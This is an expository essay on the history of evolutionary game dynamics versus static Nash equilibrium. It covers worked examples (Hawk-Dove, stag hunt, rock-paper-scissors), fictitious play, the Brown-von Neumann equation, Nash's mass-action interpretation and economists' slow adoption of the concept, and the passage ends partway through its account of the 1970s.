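# Evolutionary game dynamics and static Nash equilibrium: why the dynamic side of game theory lagged and what revived it

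## Static and dynamic analysis of a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. Economists use it to study bargaining and competition between firms, and biologists use it to study fights between animals. A theorist can analyse such a situation statically by looking for a combination of choices that nobody has a reason to leave and treating it as the prediction. In a dynamic analysis, the theorist starts from a rule for how people or animals change what they do and follows it forward in time. Since 1950 the main static tool has been the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. Dynamic models of games are just as old, but few people worked on them until biologists took them up in the 1970s and economists in the late 1980s. Evolutionary game theory, the branch that grew out of that work, mostly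 concerns large populations.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. Payoffs are numbers. In economics they measure how much a player likes the outcome, and in biology they measure reproductive success. A two-player game can be written as a table called a payoff matrix.

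The biologist John Maynard Smith used a game called Hawk-Dove to explain why animals often threaten each other instead of fighting. Two animals want the same resource, worth 2. A Hawk attacks and fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove threatens but retreats if attacked. Two Doves share the resource and get 1 each. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining 2 or suffering an injury worth −4, for an average of −1. The matrix gives the payoff to the animal whose strategy is listed on the left.

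| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' strategies. Here the best response to a Hawk is Dove (0 is better than −1), and the best response to a Dove is Hawk (2 is better than 1). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. One Hawk facing one Dove is a Nash equilibrium, and since either animal can be the Hawk, there are two such equilibria.

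A dominated strategy earns less than some other strategy whatever the other players do. Hawk-Dove has none when an injury lowers the payoff by 4. If an injury lowered it by only 1, two Hawks would average 0.5 each, Hawk would beat Dove against both opponents, and Dove would be dominated. Nash (1951) pointed out in *Non-Cooperative Games* that no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy. Deleting such strategies is therefore a safe first step in solving a game, and deleting one player's may cause another player's strategy to become dominated.

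Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over the available actions, and a pure strategy is the special case in which one action has probability 1. Suppose the opponent plays Hawk with probability *p*. Playing Hawk then earns −*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 3*p*, on average, and playing Dove earns 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half. Against an opponent who plays Hawk half the time, every strategy earns 0.5, so playing Hawk half the time is itself a best response. If both animals do it, they are in a third Nash equilibrium. (They would do better as two Doves, with 1 each. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the players.)

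It is not obvious why an animal would toss a coin before a fight, but the same numbers can also describe a population in which no animal does. Suppose the members of a large population meet at random, and each is always a Hawk or always a Dove. The population state is the share of members using each strategy at a given time. It is a Nash equilibrium if no member could earn more by switching. Sandholm (2007) notes in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that, when members meet at random, the equilibrium states of the population are exactly the equilibria of the two-player game in which both players use the same strategy. So a population of half Hawks and half Doves is in equilibrium even though no member randomises.

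The two equilibria with one Hawk and one Dove do not apply in this setting, because animals that meet as strangers cannot settle which plays Hawk and which plays Dove. This often causes confusion. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes Hawk-Dove as a game without pure equilibria, which is true only if both animals must use the same strategy.

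### Rock-paper-scissors and the stag hunt

In rock-paper-scissors, a win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. For any pair of pure strategies, at least one player could do better by switching, so the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, gives the intuition that a player who meets the same opponent many times can avoid exploitation only by choosing each sign a third of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to use this mixed strategy, against which each sign has an expected payoff of 0.

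The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, and who will leave without scruple if a hare runs past. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats the story as a prototype of the social contract. With two hunters:

| | against Stag | against Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 |

Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium and so is both hunting hare. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability three quarters. Hunting stag then earns an average of 4 × 3/4 = 3, the same as the certain 3 from a hare.

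### Existence, convergence and selection

These games let us separate three easily confused questions: whether an equilibrium exists, whether play will reach one, and, if there are several, which one it will reach.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The proof maps each combination of mixed strategies to the set of combinations that are best responses to it. This mapping meets the conditions of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set. That combination is a best response to itself, so it is an equilibrium. Nash's 1951 paper replaced this with a proof based on Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem. Neither proof requires the players to move from one combination to another.

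So the theorem does not establish whether play converges to an equilibrium. Mailath's *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (1997) illustrates this gap with a stag hunt among workers, where a team's output depends on whoever works least. Bruce works hard because he expects everyone else to, while Sheila takes it easy because she expects everyone else to. Each strategy belongs to some equilibrium, but the two together do not form one. At least one of them has the wrong expectation. The definition of equilibrium requires expectations to be correct but does not explain how they become so.

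Mailath considers four common explanations of why players would play a Nash equilibrium. First, they might talk beforehand, but sometimes they can't, and when their interests differ the talk becomes a bargaining game with the same problem. Second, they might all know a theory that predicts how they will play. Such a theory must predict an equilibrium, but this explanation assumes the theory that is missing. Third, one way of playing might stand out as obvious, as stopping at a red light does. Fourth, they might learn from experience. Mailath thinks learning is the best explanation, and it is the only one that requires a dynamic, since learning takes time and may not end at an equilibrium.

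Equilibrium selection is hardest in the stag hunt. Hunting stag together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it pays more. But a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, which makes hare the risk-dominant choice. Nash observed in his 1950 note that any two equilibria give the players the same payoffs in two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not in general. His 1951 paper includes a small game with two pure equilibria, one of which he labels an example of instability, though the existence theorem does not distinguish between them.

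### Following play over time

A dynamic is a rule that gives the change over time in the population state, or in a player's mixed strategy. In a simple example, each member of the population occasionally compares payoffs with another member picked at random. If the other earns more, the member copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population this produces the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.

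When a Hawk-Dove population starts with 10% Hawks, a Hawk mostly meets Doves and earns 1.7 on average, while a Dove earns 0.9, so the share of Hawks grows. Under the replicator equation, it rises to 19% after one unit of time, then to 28%, 36%, 41% and 45% after each further unit. Growth slows as the payoffs draw together, and the share approaches 50%. If the population starts with 90% Hawks, the share falls toward 50% instead. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2016) includes the general result that, from any mixed start, the share of Hawks tends to the value of the resource divided by the cost of injury, which here is 2/4, or 50%.

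The stag hunt goes differently. With 80% of the population hunting stag, a stag hunter earns 3.2 and a hare hunter 3, so stag hunting spreads to everyone. With 70% a stag hunter earns 2.8, and it dies out. Both games fit on a line:

```
Hawk-Dove, share of Hawks
0% ○ → → → → → ● ← ← ← ← ← ○ 100%
              50%

Stag hunt, share hunting stag
0% ● ← ← ← ← ← ← ← ← ○ → → ● 100%
                    75%
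```

Every circle is a rest point, a state that the dynamic leaves unchanged. The filled circles are asymptotically stable, meaning that the population returns after any small disturbance. At an open circle, even the smallest disturbance moves the population away for good. The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is an open circle, so we would not expect to observe it for long, even though it is a Nash equilibrium like the other two.

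Not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. A population of only Doves is at rest under the copying rule because there is no Hawk to copy, but a single Hawk would earn twice as much as the Doves. *Evolutionary games on graphs* states that, under the replicator equation, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. This does not guarantee that a population will converge to an equilibrium, because it may never come to rest.

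Rock-paper-scissors is the standard case. In a population with 60% Rock and 20% each of Paper and Scissors, Paper earns 0.4, Rock 0 and Scissors −0.4, so Paper grows. Once Paper is common, Scissors does well, and then Rock does well again. Under the replicator equation, the population follows a closed loop and never reaches the equilibrium of one third each. The three payoffs always sum to zero and the population's average payoff is always zero, so the three growth rates also sum to zero and the product of the three shares stays fixed. That product is 0.024 on this path and about 0.037 at the equilibrium. A population that starts exactly at the equilibrium stays there. After a small disturbance, it stays on a small loop around the equilibrium instead of returning to it, so the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable.

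Other rules can produce different outcomes in the same game. Sandholm's 2007 survey compares five dynamics on rock-paper-scissors with these payoffs, and the four that do not work by copying all approach one third each from any starting point. The rule can also decide which equilibrium a population reaches. The textbook chapter *Introduction to evolutionary game theory* has a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If 80% of the population plays A, the copying rule leads everyone to A. Now suppose that people instead try each option once, against a fresh opponent each time, and keep whichever earned more, choosing at random after a tie. The trial of B meets a B-player 20% of the time and earns 2, more than A can earn. In another 16% of cases both trials earn nothing, and half of those people pick B. So 28% choose B, up from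 20%, and B keeps spreading until everyone plays it.

### A different use of the word "dynamic"

Textbooks often use "dynamic game" in a different sense, for a game with moves in sequence, such as chess or a series of wage offers. A strategy in such a game is a complete plan, fixed in advance, for every situation that could come up, and the analyst looks for an equilibrium among these plans. The same is true when players repeat a game. *Introduction to evolutionary game theory* remarks that the players could post their plans and leave robots to carry them out. In this analysis, nobody revises a plan in the light of experience. Nash's 1951 paper also uses the word in this sense when it mentions a "dynamical" approach to cooperation, which turns the steps of a negotiation into moves in a larger game and then looks for the equilibria of that game.

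### The historical question

Models of how behaviour changes were available from the start. According to Sandholm (2005) in *Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, George Brown and John von Neumann published a set of differential equations for computing the equilibria of zero-sum games in 1950, the same year as Nash's note. The approach took hold only in 1978, when the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker, writing for biologists, introduced what became the replicator equation. Economists took it up about ten years later. By then, according to Samuelson (2002) in *Evolution and Game Theory*, research on games had come to focus on whether to expect equilibrium play and, if so, which equilibrium.

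Those are the questions of convergence and selection, which Nash's theorem left open. Why did game theorists take so long to use dynamics to answer them, when they had the equations in 1950, and what changed their minds?

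## Dynamic ideas in the founding texts, 1944 to 1951

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In the first chapter they called their theory "thoroughly static" and added that a dynamic theory "would unquestionably be more complete and therefore preferable." They wrote that experience in other sciences, such as mechanics, had shown that it was futile to attempt a dynamic theory before understanding the static side thoroughly.

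Von Neumann and Morgenstern also conceded that any static theory involves some dynamic reasoning. An equilibrium is a state with no tendency to change, and to check this the theorist must ask what would happen if someone moved away from it. They considered such reasoning rudimentary. A real dynamic theory would have to describe the exact motion, usually far from equilibrium, and they thought this required much deeper knowledge.

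In 1950, von Neumann and George Brown published equations as a method of calculation. Brown had already devised a different dynamic on his own for the same purpose.

### Fictitious play

Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that a two-person zero-sum game has a value, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee with a suitable mixed strategy. The second player has a mixed strategy that prevents the first from averaging more. A pair of such strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Finding one by hand is laborious when the payoff matrix is large.

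In a 1949 report for the US Air Force-funded RAND Corporation, *Some notes on computation of games solutions*, Brown proposed finding a game's value by imagining two people who play it repeatedly. Each tallies the other's past choices, treats the tally as a mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. The method is called fictitious play because the play happens only in the calculation. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players take turns, so the second sees the first's latest choice before responding, whereas in most later work both players update at once.

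Here is a run of Brown's version for rock-paper-scissors. The first player starts with Rock. When two or more signs are equally good, a player repeats the previous choice if it is among them. Each tally lists how many times the player has chosen Rock, Paper and Scissors, in that order.

| Round | First player | Tally | Second player | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 0, 1, 0 |
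| 2 | Scissors | 1, 0, 1 | Rock | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 1, 1 | Rock | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 2, 1, 1 |
| 5 | Paper | 1, 3, 1 | Scissors | 2, 1, 2 |
| 6 | Rock | 2, 3, 1 | Scissors | 2, 1, 3 |
| 7 | Rock | 3, 3, 1 | Paper | 2, 2, 3 |
| 8 | Rock | 4, 3, 1 | Paper | 2, 3, 3 |
| 9 | Scissors | 4, 3, 2 | Paper | 2, 4, 3 |
| 10 | Scissors | 4, 3, 3 | Paper | 2, 5, 3 |
| 11 | Scissors | 4, 3, 4 | Rock | 3, 5, 3 |
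| 12 | Scissors | 4, 3, 5 | Rock | 4, 5, 3 |

In round 4, for example, the first player faces a record of two Rocks and one Paper. Paper would have won twice and tied once, so the first player chooses Paper. After 12 rounds, each player has used every sign between 25% and 42% of the time, compared with one third at equilibrium. The choices do not settle, and in this run the players repeat a sign for longer and longer before changing. Berger notes that if the choices did settle, they would have reached an equilibrium in pure strategies. This game has none, so only the frequencies can converge.

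Brown conjectured that the method always finds the value of a zero-sum game. Julia Robinson, another mathematician at RAND, proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951). Her proof uses the lower and upper limits that the tallies put on the value at every round. If the first player adopted the frequencies of round 12 as a mixed strategy, the second player's best reply would be Rock, which beats five Scissors and loses to three Papers. The first player would then lose an average of 2/12, so the value is at least −1/6. Similarly, the first player can win at most 1/12 on average against the second player's frequencies, so the value is at most 1/12. The true value is 0. Robinson showed that both limits converge to the value, from any start and with either order of updating. The alternating version seemed to be faster in her numerical examples.

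The proof uses the distance between the two limits multiplied by the number of rounds, here called the gap. In the run above, the gap is 2 after the first round and 3 after the twelfth. Robinson had to show that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When each player has only one strategy, the gap is zero. She then assumed that the theorem holds for every smaller game made by deleting strategies, and divided the play into long blocks of equal length.

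In some blocks there is a strategy that is never a best response. Neither player uses it during the block, so they are in effect playing a smaller game, and the gap grows very little per round. This step is possible because the theorem covers any starting tallies. In the other blocks every strategy is a best response at some moment, so none can be far behind the best when the block ends. The gap is then at most four times the block's length times the largest payoff in the matrix, regardless of how many rounds came before. After the last such block the gap grows only slowly. The distance between the limits is the gap divided by the number of rounds, so it shrinks to zero as play continues.

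The theorem does not hold for all games. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a game in 1964 in which the frequencies cycle forever.

### The Brown–von Neumann equation

Brown and von Neumann's 1950 paper describes continuous motion instead of rounds. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, gives their equation in a general form. Take a game in which both players have the same strategies and payoffs, and let *x*ᵢ be the share of a population that uses strategy *i*. Let *k*ᵢ be the amount by which the strategy's payoff exceeds the population average, or zero if it does not exceed it. The rate of change of the share is then

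```
xᵢ′ = kᵢ − xᵢ (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)
```

Only strategies that beat the average have a positive first term. The second term takes the same proportion from every share, which keeps the total at 100%. Strategies at or below the average therefore all shrink at the same proportional rate.

Unlike the replicator equation, this one lets unused strategies appear, so an all-Dove population does not stay at rest. The population is at rest only if no strategy beats the average, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

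Brown and von Neumann proved that their dynamic always converges to the set of equilibria in symmetric zero-sum games. Hofbauer proves this by showing that the sum of the strategies' squared excess payoffs keeps falling toward zero. In rock-paper-scissors, which is such a game, the population circles forever under the replicator equation but converges to one third of each strategy under Brown and von Neumann's equation.

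Neither dynamic began as a theory of behaviour. Brown's aim was to solve zero-sum games, though he explained fictitious play by asking readers to picture two statisticians who keep records of each other's choices. His 1951 paper appeared in a volume from a RAND-supported conference on applying mathematics to economics, held in Chicago in June 1949. *Book Reviews* (1952) lists "problems of computation" as one of the volume's four headings.

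### Nash's three proofs as dynamics

Nash gave three proofs that an equilibrium exists, in his 1950 note, his 1950 doctoral thesis and his 1951 article. In each, he found a fixed point of a rule that assigns to every population state *x* another state or a set of states. Hofbauer's idea is to let the population move continuously toward a state the rule assigns, so the three proofs give three dynamics.

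The rule in the 1950 note assigns to each state its best responses. The corresponding motion is the best-response dynamic:

```
x′ = b − x,   where b is a best response to x
```

In each short interval, a few members of the population reconsider and switch to whatever strategy is best at that moment, without anticipating what others will do. This process is also the continuous form of fictitious play. In round 12 of fictitious play, a player's frequencies move one twelfth of the way toward the strategy just chosen, and in round 13 they move one thirteenth. The steps get smaller but always point toward a best response. In symmetric zero-sum games, the most that anyone could gain by switching falls at a constant proportional rate under the continuous process. A maximum gain of 0.4 at the start falls to about 0.15 after one unit of time and to less than 0.003 after five.

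A best response can jump from one strategy to another after a tiny change in the state. Nash's thesis avoids these jumps with a sequence of smoother rules. Each rule gives weight only to strategies whose payoffs are within a set tolerance of the best, and more weight to those closer to the best. Nash then let the tolerance shrink to zero. If the state moves toward the one that such a rule assigns, the result is a smoothed best-response dynamic. Economists wrote down dynamics of this type only in the 1990s, usually with weights that rise exponentially with payoff.

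The 1951 article has the simplest rule. With *k*ᵢ as above, the new share of strategy *i* is

```
(xᵢ + kᵢ) / (1 + k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)
```

Subtracting the old share *x*ᵢ from the new share in Nash's map gives the right-hand side of the Brown–von Neumann equation, divided by 1 + *k*₁ + … + *k*ₙ. The map and the equation therefore point in the same direction from every state and differ only in speed. Hofbauer calls the equation the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic.

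The rules can be compared on the population of 60% Rock, 20% Paper and 20% Scissors, in which the three signs earn 0, 0.4 and −0.4. These are the rates of change per unit of time, in percentage points:

| Dynamic | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response | −60 | +80 | −20 |
| Smoothed, with Nash's weights and a tolerance of 0.5 | −43 | +63 | −20 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | −24 | +32 | −8 |
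| Replicator | 0 | +8 | −8 |

Nothing in the proofs suggests that Nash saw them this way, since he needed only the fixed points. Hofbauer thinks it "not impossible" that the Brown–von Neumann paper inspired the third proof. Nash spent the summer of 1950 at RAND, where Brown was working, and his article reached the journal on October 11. Hofbauer has no evidence beyond these dates and the resemblance between the two. Nash's thesis contains better evidence that he thought about how players arrive at an equilibrium.

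### The mass-action interpretation

Nash submitted his thesis in May 1950. Near the end, in a section called "Motivation and Interpretation", he tried in two ways to connect equilibrium points with observable events.

Nash called the first the mass-action interpretation. Each position in the game is filled by a population, and each play brings together one randomly drawn member of each population. The members need not know the structure of the game or be able to reason in complicated ways. They only collect experience of how well the pure strategies do. He also assumed a "stable average frequency" with which the average member of each population uses each strategy. Since members of different populations do not collaborate, the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of the separate frequencies.

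The frequencies in a population thus act as a mixed strategy. Over many plays, the average payoff to a pure strategy equals its expected payoff against the mixed strategies in the other positions. Nash supposed that members learn these averages from experience. If so, they will use only strategies with the highest average. Every strategy in use is then a best response, which is the condition for an equilibrium. He added that the populations need not be large if the assumptions still hold, and that groups in economics or international politics may be playing a non-cooperative game without knowing it.

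The argument rules out states in which experience would make people change strategy. For example, a Hawk-Dove population with 30% Hawks cannot stay as it is, because the Doves would learn that Hawk has a higher payoff and switch.

But this shows only that frequencies, if they are stable, form an equilibrium. Nash assumed the stability and did not derive it. He gave no rule for what happens at 30%, after the first Doves switch, so he did not prove that the population ever settles. In rock-paper-scissors under the replicator equation it doesn't, and the members never face the constant averages they are supposed to learn. Nash came close to admitting the problem when he wrote that he expected only an approximate equilibrium in practice, because people's information, their use of it and the stability of the frequencies would all be imperfect. Giocoli's history of the concept, *Nash Equilibrium*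 (2004), goes further than Nash's text in concluding that the average player can learn equilibrium behaviour and converge to it.

Jörgen Weibull later filled part of the gap with results he presented at a Nobel seminar in Stockholm, published in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). He showed that if people move toward strategies that do better than average, including ones that nobody uses yet, every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If people can only imitate strategies already in use, a rest point may not be a Nash equilibrium. But if all strategies are present at the start and the population converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium, under a mild condition on which strategies grow. Nash's conclusion is therefore correct for a wide class of rules, provided that the population converges.

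### The rationalistic interpretation

Nash's second interpretation is for a game that people play only once. He asked what a "rational" prediction of rational play would look like, and required that it be unique, that the players be able to work it out, and that knowing it not lead any of them to act against it. The last requirement leads to equilibrium, because a player who expects the others to follow the prediction must have no reason to depart from it.

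Nash called this interpretation of equilibrium "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing" one. It requires players to have full knowledge of the game and includes no passage of time or learning.

Uniqueness is a strong requirement. Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that when each player picks a strategy from any of them, the result is again an equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games always have this property, but the stag hunt does not, because combining Stag from one equilibrium with Hare from the other does not produce an equilibrium. For such games Nash could offer only the hope of finding good heuristic reasons to narrow down the equilibria. Under the mass-action interpretation, he wrote, solutions in this sense have no great significance. He did not explain why, but if a population is already at rest in one equilibrium, no theory is needed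 to exclude the others.

### How the passage disappeared

The 1951 article follows the thesis closely but omits both interpretations, and Nash did not publish them anywhere else. The mathematician Harold Kuhn, who had been a graduate student with Nash at Princeton, said at the 1994 seminar that he had always considered the first six and the last six of the thesis's 27 typed pages the most important. The interpretations are in the last six.

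At the end of the seminar, Kuhn asked Nash why he had left the interpretations out, and Nash said he did not remember. He recalled that his adviser, Albert Tucker, had changed the form of the thesis. Material on cooperative games went into a separate paper for *Econometrica*, and what could pass as mathematics went to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Perhaps, Nash said, the text "was just pruned down in style for the Annals." Kuhn thought an editor or reviewer there might have made the cuts. Nobody has a better explanation, so there is no reason to say that Nash had lost faith in the argument.

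The passage remained almost unknown until 1993 and 1994, when Weibull and Jonas Björnerstedt drew attention to it in one paper and the historian Robert Leonard did so in another. Hofbauer writes that Leonard's paper came as a big surprise. A volume of Nash's essays reprinted the section in 1996. By then biologists had been modelling large populations whose members meet at random for more than twenty years, without knowing that Nash had described the same idea. Other game theorists had soon arrived at the rationalistic interpretation independently, and it became the standard one. Giocoli believes that economists of the 1950s would have found the population interpretation more useful.

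## Why equilibrium analysis prevailed until the 1980s

Game theorists kept almost entirely to static analysis from 1944 to the 1980s. For much of that time they preferred other static concepts to Nash equilibrium, and most economists ignored all of these concepts. Nash equilibrium became common in economics only around 1980, so it was still a fairly new standard tool when economists finally read Nash's mass-action passage in the 1990s.

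### The slow reception of Nash's concept

Giocoli reports, from Oehler's citation counts in *Speaking Axiomatically* (1990), that authors cited Nash's 1950 note 63 times from 1966 to 1983, or three to four times a year, and von Neumann's 1928 paper 50 times. These figures leave out Nash's 1951 article, which some authors may have cited instead, but textbooks also gave Nash equilibrium little attention. The 1982 edition of Guillermo Owen's widely used *Game Theory* mentions it on two of its more than three hundred pages. Giocoli dates the arrival of game theory in standard economics textbooks to David Kreps's 1990 textbook.

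The link to economics was already known, so ignorance of it does not explain the neglect. Martin Shubik, an economist who was a graduate student at Princeton with Nash, immediately told him that Augustin Cournot had used essentially the same solution in his 1838 theory of competition between two firms. Shubik, whose recollection appears in Organizations and Markets' *Essays on Cournot* (2008), also said that economists at the time "virtually ignored" game theory of any kind.

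Game theorists mostly worked on cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements, and studied which coalitions could form and how their members would divide the gains. Okada describes this as the main field of the 1950s and 1960s in *The History and Present State of Game Theory*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had given it about half of their book, and according to Kuhn they criticised Nash's alternative in public several times. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash and the German economist Reinhard Selten, said at the Nobel seminar that Nash's distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games had at first encouraged people to develop them as separate subjects, with more effort going into the cooperative one. The balance shifted between about 1970 and 1980.

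*Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson, 1999) shows the drawback of this preference with an example from a 1948 review of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Two buyers want an object from one seller; one is willing to pay more, but the other knows more about the prices of similar objects. An economist today would ask how the informed buyer might mislead the other, but the reviewer worked out which coalitions could form. That analysis leaves out the question of misleading because it assumes that people choose their allies before anyone has learned anything and then act as one.

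Cooperative theory was no more dynamic than Nash's. The shift of the 1970s therefore replaced one static approach with another.

Kuhn gave two reasons why economists took fifty years to recognise game theory. Von Neumann's theory was too mathematical for them, so mathematicians developed it almost alone. Its funding also came at first from American military agencies, which wanted answers about missile defence and duels between fighter aircraft.

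The first reason applies to the average economist but not to mathematical economists. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie used fixed-point theorems to prove that competitive markets have an equilibrium, and Myerson writes that Nash's theorem directly inspired the early proofs. These economists could follow Nash's mathematics but chose not to use his equilibrium concept to analyze games.

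Military funding may explain more of the lack of dynamics than Kuhn claimed. A duel is a zero-sum game, so an optimal strategy guarantees the game's value no matter how the opponent learns. Once Robinson had proved that fictitious play could calculate such strategies, the military had little reason to study it as a model of behaviour.

### Cournot's two firms

Outside zero-sum games a player's best choice depends on what the others will do, and economists already had a long quarrel over how to handle this. It concerned Cournot's model, in which two owners of mineral springs each decide how much water to sell. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the price is 8 minus the total quantity. If one firm sells *q*, the other earns most by selling (8 − *q*)/2. Each is playing a best response when both sell 8/3, or about 2.67, which gives each a profit of 7.1. (If they could agree to sell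 2 each they would earn 8.)

Cournot also described how the firms reach equilibrium. Suppose Firm 1 has the market to itself and sells 4. Firm 2 enters with its best response, 2. Firm 1 then cuts its sales to 3, Firm 2 raises its own to 2.5, Firm 1 cuts again to 2.75, and both quantities approach 2.67.

Each firm wrongly assumes at every step that the other will keep its output unchanged. Firm 1 cuts its output from 4 to 3 because that would raise its profit from 8 to 9 if Firm 2 went on selling 2. But Firm 2 responds by selling 2.5, and Firm 1 earns only 7.5, less than if it had stayed at 4. In 1949 the economist William Fellner criticised Cournot's firms for this myopia and rejected both the equilibrium and the path to it. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, objects that a bad account of how firms reach a point does not show that the point is not an equilibrium. The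 objection is logically correct, but most economists of the 1940s wanted both an equilibrium and a good account of how firms reach it.

Game theorists got around the problem by treating a strategy as a complete plan, an idea that the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921 and von Neumann developed in 1928. Players can then choose their plans before play starts, without seeing each other's. Myerson regards this as the answer to Cournot's critics. If Firm 2 can react next year to what Firm 1 does this year, it has more strategies than Cournot allowed, but the two firms still choose their strategies independently.

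Game theorists probably felt so little need for a dynamic theory mainly because their definition of a strategy already covered time, reaction and even negotiation. But it did not cover how players come to have correct expectations about each other's plans.

### Giocoli and Binmore on the missing dynamics

Giocoli argues that this gap is why economists neglected Nash equilibrium. In the 1930s Friedrich Hayek, Erik Lindahl and John Hicks had defined an economic equilibrium as a state in which everyone's plans are compatible. The next question was how people revise their plans until they fit together, and economists were still working on it after the war. Nash's thesis suggested a possible answer, the mass-action interpretation, but his published papers offered a fixed-point theorem instead.

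The game theorist Ken Binmore had argued the opposite in 1996, in his introduction to Nash's collected essays. He thought the mass-action passage would have hurt Nash equilibrium because it resembled the adjustment process for which economists had attacked Cournot. On this view, the concept succeeded because it let economists discuss the equilibrium without first having to "tie down the dynamics".

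Contemporary reactions support Giocoli. In 1953 Leonid Hurwicz rejected Nash equilibrium both as advice to players and as a description of their behaviour. He argued that a player who is unsure what the other will do might lose heavily by playing an equilibrium strategy, and would be wiser to limit the possible losses. He made an exception for competitive markets, where he thought people could reasonably take the behaviour of others as given. Shubik objected in 1952 that two firms with full information would cooperate, and that firms without it could not find the equilibrium. As Giocoli points out, the second objection does not apply to the mass-action interpretation, in which players don't need to know the game, but Shubik could not have known that from Nash's published article.

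In the summer of 1953, the economist Marc Nerlove reached a similar verdict in *Some Notes on Cournot and the Bargaining Problem*, a note he did not publish until much later (Nerlove, 2017). He argued that Nash's equilibrium point contains Cournot's main contribution and is open to the main criticism of Cournot.

In *Strategy and Market Structure* (1959), Shubik made Nash equilibrium the centre of a theory of competition between a few firms and reinterpreted Cournot's work as a precursor. If two firms were at Cournot's point, he wrote, neither would have a reason to change its output. He added, "This does not explain how or why the individuals move to this point." His interpretation left out the sequence of reactions that had been the usual reading of Cournot.

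Giocoli argues that Nash equilibrium was so foreign to economists that Shubik, one of its few supporters, had to find it a respectable history in Cournot, and even then they ignored it. But Shubik also chose to promote the concept without the dynamics, as one would expect if Binmore is right that the dynamics were the part of the theory that embarrassed people. Leonard (1994), in *Reading Cournot, Reading Nash*, treats the joining of the two names as a change in how theorists read both authors rather than the discovery of a precursor. Streb disagrees about the timing, since Hurwicz had already reported in 1953 that Arrow and others saw Nash's solution to the mineral-water problem as essentially Cournot's. Leonard can still be right about the reading, because theorists could recognise the same point in both theories without dropping, as Shubik did, Cournot's account of how firms reach it.

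The mass-action passage probably would not have persuaded someone like Fellner in the case of two firms. In a large population whose members meet at random, one member's change of strategy has almost no effect on what the next opponent does, so it is reasonable to ignore reactions. Nash did not insist on large populations, but his assumption of stable frequencies is hard to defend when two firms face each other year after year and each can see and answer the other's moves. Giocoli takes his clearest evidence from competition between a few firms, which is where Nash's learning story is weakest.

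Brown's 1951 paper on fictitious play also gave a similar account. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa rejected Nash equilibrium as a general theory of rational play, because many games have several equilibria and the theory gives a player no way to choose among them. They still accepted that it might describe behaviour that people had reached by trial and error, but economists did not take up this idea or Brown's.

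The timing is also a problem for Giocoli's explanation. Economists adopted Nash equilibrium around 1980, when its published justification was no more dynamic than in 1951. The lack of an account of learning can help explain the early hostility, but it cannot have held the concept back until 1980, because the account was still missing when economists adopted the concept. Binmore's explanation has the opposite weakness. Economists could already use Nash equilibrium to avoid dynamics in 1951, but they did not want to for nearly thirty years.

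### What changed in the 1970s

Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, singles out two new problems that economists faced by the 1970s. One was asymmetric information, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not. The other was competition between a few firms, where the theories of perfect competition and monopoly did not apply.

Economists first tried to handle asymmetric information without game theory, and some of them turned to dynamics. In Michael Spence's model, employers use education to judge ability. To explain where the probabilities employers assign came from, Spence suggested that they might be rest points of an adjustment process in the population. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, studying insurance, thought that the right notion of equilibrium might depend on how quickly firms respond to each other.

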